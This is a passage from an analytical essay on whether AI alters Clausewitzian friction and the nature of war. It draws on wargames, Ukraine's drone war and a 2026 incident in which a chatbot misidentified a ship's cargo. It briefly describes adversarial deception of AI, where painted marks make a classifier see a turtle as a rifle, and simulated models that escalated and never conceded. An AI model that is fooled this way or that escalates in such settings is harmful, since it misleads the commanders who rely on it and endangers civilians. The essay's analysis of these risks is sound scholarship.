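If an army of machines won a war in which every attack went as planned, a defender of Clausewitz could reply that friction was present and the army overcame it, or that such a one-sided affair was not really a war. *Will Artificial General Intelligence Change the Nature of War?* (Compagnoni, 2023) comes close to the second reply. It suggests that conscious machines far more intelligent than people would not change the nature of war, but that an "AGI-war" would have a different nature of its own. By this reasoning, nothing could change war's nature, because anything different enough would get a new name. Step 2 is then true by definition, so it doesn't help the commander predict how a munition will behave in the valley.

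The prediction in step 4 can be tested if somebody says what would refute it. Before each attack, staff could write down how likely it is to succeed and how many wrong strikes they expect. If they predicted that 99 out of 100 attacks would succeed and were right, month after month, against an enemy that kept changing its decoys and jamming, that would be strong evidence that friction no longer mattered much. If their forecasts were accurate in the first month but poor after the enemy adapted, that would support Clausewitz.

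The evidence from Ukraine is mixed. Automated guidance appears to have made drone missions far more likely to succeed, but better jamming soon made another new drone obsolete. Hoffman asks whether the theory's defenders set the standard too high by demanding that a part of war's nature disappear before they admit any change. Losing far fewer drones matters to a commander even if war's nature is the same.

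### From lifting the fog to AI command

In 2000 the American admiral William Owens published *Lifting the Fog of War*, whose title sums up the hopes people had for sensors and networks after the Gulf War. Hughes (2020), in *Fog, Friction, and Thinking Machines*, recalls that the networks fell short of these hopes, and that one commentator complained of a "fog of systems" instead.

Predictions about military AI now concern commanders' decisions as much as their view of the battlefield. Work predicted that learning machines would give more and more commanders *coup d'œil*, the quick grasp of a situation that Clausewitz prized. Matei and Reed (2025), in *Mission Command's Asymmetric Advantage Through AI-Driven Data Management*, want AI to condense reports for commanders and turn them into short guidance for the troops. Lacey forecasts battles run by AI even if the fog of war remains, because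 a machine that acts on a poor picture in two seconds may beat a staff that acts on a slightly better one in an hour. He still wants officers to understand war as deeply as they can.

Sceptics answer that technology moves friction elsewhere. Nikolas Gardner takes this view in the Naval War College Review article *Clausewitzian Friction and Twenty-First-Century War*, and Hughes, a US Air Force pilot, gives four reasons for expecting AI to thicken the fog:

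- Armies respond to better tools by asking more of each person. Bombers that once needed nearly a dozen crew now fly with two.
- Machines interpret people's actions differently from other people.
- Faster weapons leave less time to think.
- AI helps an enemy to deceive people, and is itself open to deception. Engineers daubed paint on a small model turtle and an algorithm consistently identified it as a rifle.

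Hughes's second reason is the most interesting. Hughes describes a RAND Corporation wargame in which a player withdrew forces to calm a crisis, and the machines tended to treat the withdrawal as an advantage to pursue. Two commanders have one relationship to misread, but if each also has a machine that interprets events, there are four parties and six relationships. But one wargame can't show how often such misreadings would happen, and the machines of 2020 were much cruder than today's. Hughes's first reason shows only that individuals stay busy, and an army still gains something if it flies the same missions with a sixth of the crew.

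A recent incident shows friction moving in practice. Lillis and Cohen (2026) reported for CNN, in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, that in spring 2026, during the war with Iran, an intelligence report warned that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. According to The Indian Express' *How an AI chatbot's false nuclear warning almost triggered US-China war*, an analyst gave a chatbot details from the ship's manifest together with classified signals intelligence, and the chatbot misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to write up the finding. Armed personnel were getting ready to board and aircraft were in the air when officials looked more closely at the report and called off the operation.

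The second use of AI, to draft the report, may have done as much harm as the first. Ynetnews' *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* notes that the report had the standard format that decision-makers are used to trusting. A clumsy note from a tired analyst might have drawn questions sooner, so automating the drafting removed a small, unintended check. The account comes from anonymous sources, and CNN could not establish what the ship was carrying or which chatbot the analyst used. One source told CNN that similar errors had occurred elsewhere in the intelligence services.

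Even if friction moves, the total need not stay the same. In the earlier example, a plan with twenty steps, each 98% reliable, succeeded 67% of the time. If automation made each step 99.5% reliable, the plan would succeed 90% of the time. The new equipment would add steps, such as charging batteries and updating software, but the plan would have to grow to about eighty steps to be as unreliable as the old one. Armies can add that much complexity, but they will not necessarily do so. The calculation assumes that the steps fail independently, which they would not if they all relied on the same faulty database.

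### Machines without fear or fatigue

Danger and exertion come first in Clausewitz's list of difficulties, and a munition feels neither. "Robots do not bleed," a Ukrainian commander says in The Cipher Brief's *Human vs. Machine*, which reports that ground robots held front-line positions for 45 days in late 2025. If soldiers' fear and fatigue cause part of friction, replacing soldiers with machines should remove that part. Hoffman largely agrees, at least for small-unit combat.

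So far, though, machines have mostly shifted fear and fatigue to other people. Operators controlled the Ukrainian robots from safer places, and the robots needed reloading every 48 hours during the 45 days. Russia's drone unit Rubicon has struck far behind the front, and one Ukrainian brigade reported losing up to 70% of its drone operators in a week. *Ghost in the Machine* (2025) cites a 2023 estimate that Ukraine was losing about 10,000 drones a month. People have to build, deliver and prepare each replacement. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) likewise describes heavy new demands on training and logistics.

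That reply weakens as the operators are removed too, and Ukraine's defence minister ultimately wants fully autonomous drones. Warfare in space is a better test because the machines there already have no crews. *Clausewitz in Space* (Carlson and Gurantz, 2022) identifies four sources of friction: the space environment, the limits on how spacecraft can manoeuvre, poor intelligence, and dependence on complex technology. None of these depends on human fear. Hoffman expects autonomous weapons on the ground to have their own sources of friction, including mechanical failure, software that gets worse in use, and machines that learn something their makers did not intend.

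The objection therefore succeeds against part of the theory. Danger and exertion would affect an army of machines much less, and a short attack over open sea might involve little friction. But most of the commander's problems in the valley did not come from danger or exertion. The refugees and the decoys would cause just as much trouble for a machine.

### A theory written for human commanders

Clausewitz's account of genius is about people, and so is much of his trinity of passion, chance and policy. Gardner's *Clausewitzian Friction and Twenty-First-Century War* stresses, according to an abstract, that friction will remain as long as humans are involved. This leaves open whether it would remain without them.

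Hoffman considers each part of the trinity. He thinks the public may lose interest in wars that robots fight, making wars easier for governments to start and prolong. He expects chance to survive because machines will interact unpredictably, even with others on their own side. Policy may lose some control over war because very fast attacks force governments to delegate their responses in advance. Hoffman concludes that autonomy will change war's nature to some degree but that friction will endure. He can therefore drop step 2 of the usual defence and keep its conclusion.

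Ford makes a related point about passion in *From the Ontology of War to the Measurement of Fighting*, arguing that weapons which kill without risk to their users undermine the central place of fighting in war. Jon Lindsay argues in *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus* that war tests how much each side is willing to suffer. Fighting with robots doesn't show this, so opponents may try to find out by attacking civilians instead or by prolonging the war.

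Clausewitz dismissed "war by algebra", in which the sides compare their strengths and skip the fighting, because people are too passionate to accept the result. Compagnoni suggests that two perfectly rational machines might accept it. They could calculate the outcome, and each could then destroy the forces it would have lost. Compagnoni also thinks a superintelligent commander would face almost no friction compared with a human one.

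If both sides in a war by algebra agree to accept a calculation of their strength instead of fighting, each gains by exaggerating that strength, even if neither is moved by passion. A clever machine can exaggerate as well as a general can. Lindsay gives bluffing as one of the reasons wars start. Unless the machines could inspect each other's forces, they might have to fight to find out which side was telling the truth.

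Compagnoni accepts that nonlinearity rules out perfect knowledge, which limits his claim about friction more than he acknowledges. In the earlier sequence of numbers, measuring the starting value a million times more precisely would add only about twenty steps of useful prediction. That might be enough to win a short battle, but not to foresee a war. The RAND simulation that Watts describes had no soldiers, yet it was unpredictable because each side reacted to events. Clausewitz's ideas about interaction apply to any two opponents that react to each other, but his chapters on courage and genius are much less relevant to machines.

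### Prediction, judgement and the models of 2026

Avi Goldfarb and Lindsay argued in *Prediction and Judgment* (2022) that AI makes people more important in war. In Lindsay's later version of the argument, a decision requires data, a prediction, a judgement and an action. Prediction means filling in missing information, such as tomorrow's weather or the identity of an object in a photograph. Judgement means deciding how much each outcome matters. A forecast can give the chance of rain, but whether to carry an umbrella depends on how much you mind getting wet. Just as cheaper bread increases the demand for butter, easier prediction makes data and judgement more valuable, so an army with AI needs more of both.

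In the earlier example of a ship's officer, software might report a 15% chance that an approaching object is a missile. An officer who thinks failing to fire at a missile is nine times as bad as hitting a friendly aircraft should fire, since the threshold is then 10%. One who thinks it is only three times as bad should hold fire, because the threshold is 25%. Better software can make the 15% estimate more accurate, but it doesn't settle how much worse one mistake is than the other.

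Lindsay wrote when ChatGPT was new. To test whether war suits automation, he used a list of eight conditions that favour automation, from the economist Erik Brynjolfsson and the computer scientist Tom Mitchell. The last column is an estimate of how progress in 2025 and 2026 has affected each of his answers.

| Condition that favours automation | War, according to Lindsay | Since 2025 |
|---|---|---|
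| Clear inputs and outputs | Hundreds of interacting factors | Partly weakened: models can work from mixed documents |
| Many past examples | Every war is unusual | Partly weakened: general models need fewer examples of each task |
| Clear goals and feedback | Goals are vague and disputed | Untouched |
| No long reasoning or common sense | Command depends on both | Weakened most |
| No need for explanations | Commanders must justify decisions | Partly weakened: models can give reasons, though perhaps not the real ones |
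| Tolerance for error | Often met, but not in nuclear operations | Untouched |
| A problem that changes slowly | Constant change | Untouched |
| No physical skill | Physical work and constant repairs | Partly weakened by drones and ground robots |

The older argument has held up worst on long chains of reasoning. Payne's models had to reason about a rival's intentions throughout a simulated crisis. Hochfellner (2026), in *Operational Art In The Digital Age*, accepts that AI can increasingly support and even emulate parts of operational planning, though he warns against relying on it uncritically. Lindsay also treated artificial general intelligence as science fiction. Lacey classed the AI of August 2026 as narrow, but he reports that the heads of the leading companies expect general AI by about 2030 or sooner. They have an interest in saying so, but confidently dismissing general AI is harder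 to defend than it was.

Lindsay's claim that judgement is a task for humans now needs restating too. Payne's models ranked outcomes whenever they chose between threatening and conceding, so a machine can produce something that functions as a judgement. Summers says that AI in targeting "reaches the verdict itself", whereas older technology only informed a human decision. But Payne's models never conceded, and no government had decided that they never should. The better argument for leaving judgement to people is that they have the authority to make it and must answer for it, however capable models become.

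An army also cannot always separate prediction from judgement. E-International Relations' *AI Enabled Decisions* (2022) compares a decision to a recipe, in which an ingredient added early flavours the whole dish. Whoever chose Lavender's training labels made a judgement about who counts as a militant, and the software then presented that judgement as a prediction.

Cameron Hunter and Bleddyn Bowen argue against AI command in *We'll never have a model of an AI major-general* (2023). They say machine learning relies on induction, which generalises from past cases, while command requires abduction, which looks for the best explanation of facts that may be new. If an enemy's air-defence vehicles have moved every night for a week but stay put tonight, induction offers little help in working out why. They may have run out of fuel, or they may be bait. Hunter and Bowen say that more data or computing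 power will not solve this problem, and they dismiss general AI as science fiction.

The chatbot that misread the Chinese ship's cargo did something very like abduction when it combined scattered facts and proposed an explanation nobody had given it. Whether it reasoned or only imitated texts in which people reason, it is now hard to claim flatly that such systems can't form hypotheses. But the explanation was wrong, and someone had to recheck the evidence to discover this. A commander needs to know how often a model's explanations are right when an enemy is trying to mislead it. That can't be inferred from progress on other tasks, and nobody can collect data on a deception the enemy has not yet tried.

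### Quotation in place of evidence

Lindsay supports his answers to the first four conditions in the table with quotations from Clausewitz. But a remark from the 1830s about Newton and algebra is not evidence about what software can calculate in 2026, and an engineer could fairly ask for test results instead.

The best reply is that the case for friction no longer depends on Clausewitz. The Patriot shootings, the Gettysburg, jamming in Ukraine and the Chinese ship would support it even if nobody had ever read him. He offers a list of things to check before the next accident, and the reply works only if someone checks them.

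Brittain-Hale and Soldaat (2026), in *AI, Automation Bias, And The Defence Of Clausewitzian Command Judgement*, show how easily evidence and analogy get mixed. They argue that AI will erode *coup d'œil* in three ways: officers will defer to software because of automation bias, armies that use similar models will miss the same surprises, and designers will build political choices into systems where commanders can't see them.

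Their evidence mainly concerns the first of these. They cite a 2024 review which found people working with AI can outperform people alone, and say the benefit fades when users accept its output without checking. They also cite research in which people in high-stakes settings accepted automated recommendations 60 to 80% of the time, even when the recommendations were demonstrably wrong. That is several times the rates Kahn and colleagues found among cadets and the public. The tasks differed, so both results could be right, but the gap is a reason not to treat either as a general rate.

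These findings show how people respond to advice at a given moment, while the claim about *coup d'œil* concerns how officers develop over a career. That claim rests on an analogy with skills that fade without practice. The analogy is plausible, since Clausewitz thought judgement came from experience. But most peacetime officers get little experience of war, and AI could give them more practice in simulations. To settle the question, an army would have to train some officers with AI and some without, then compare their decisions years later. Brittain-Hale and Soldaat want commanders to record their reasoning, colleagues to challenge it, and headquarters to keep a way of working without software. Those measures seem sensible even if the analogy is wrong, and the records would help to test it.

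### A concept that fits everything

Writers on technology have applied the term "friction" to many new things. *1+1 ≠ 2* uses "digital friction" to describe the unforeseen resistance that algorithms meet in war, and Carlson and Gurantz use "friction" for the limits on moving a satellite. If the term covers a jammed radio, a wrong label, an orbit and a frightened gunner, it doesn't explain any of them. No result can disprove an explanation based on friction either, because a writer can attribute a failed attack to friction and a successful one to a commander who overcame it.

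A general term can be useful without being an explanation. Doctors don't give "illness" as a diagnosis, since it covers both fevers and mental disorders, but hospitals can still use the term to plan what they need. "Friction" can be useful in the same way if whoever uses it also names a particular cause and predicts its effect before the attack. "There will be friction in the valley" is too vague to be proved wrong, but a commander can test and prepare for a prediction such as "Jamming will cut the link in more than half of our flights."

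Hoffman's 2017 forecasts fall somewhere between those two. He expected software to get worse in use, and Ukrainian engineers now have to retrain recognition software when Russia introduces a new drone. He also warned that compromised databases would lead commanders to miscalculate. The database behind the strike on the school in Minab was out of date, but there is no sign that anyone had tampered with it, so the case fits his warning only loosely.
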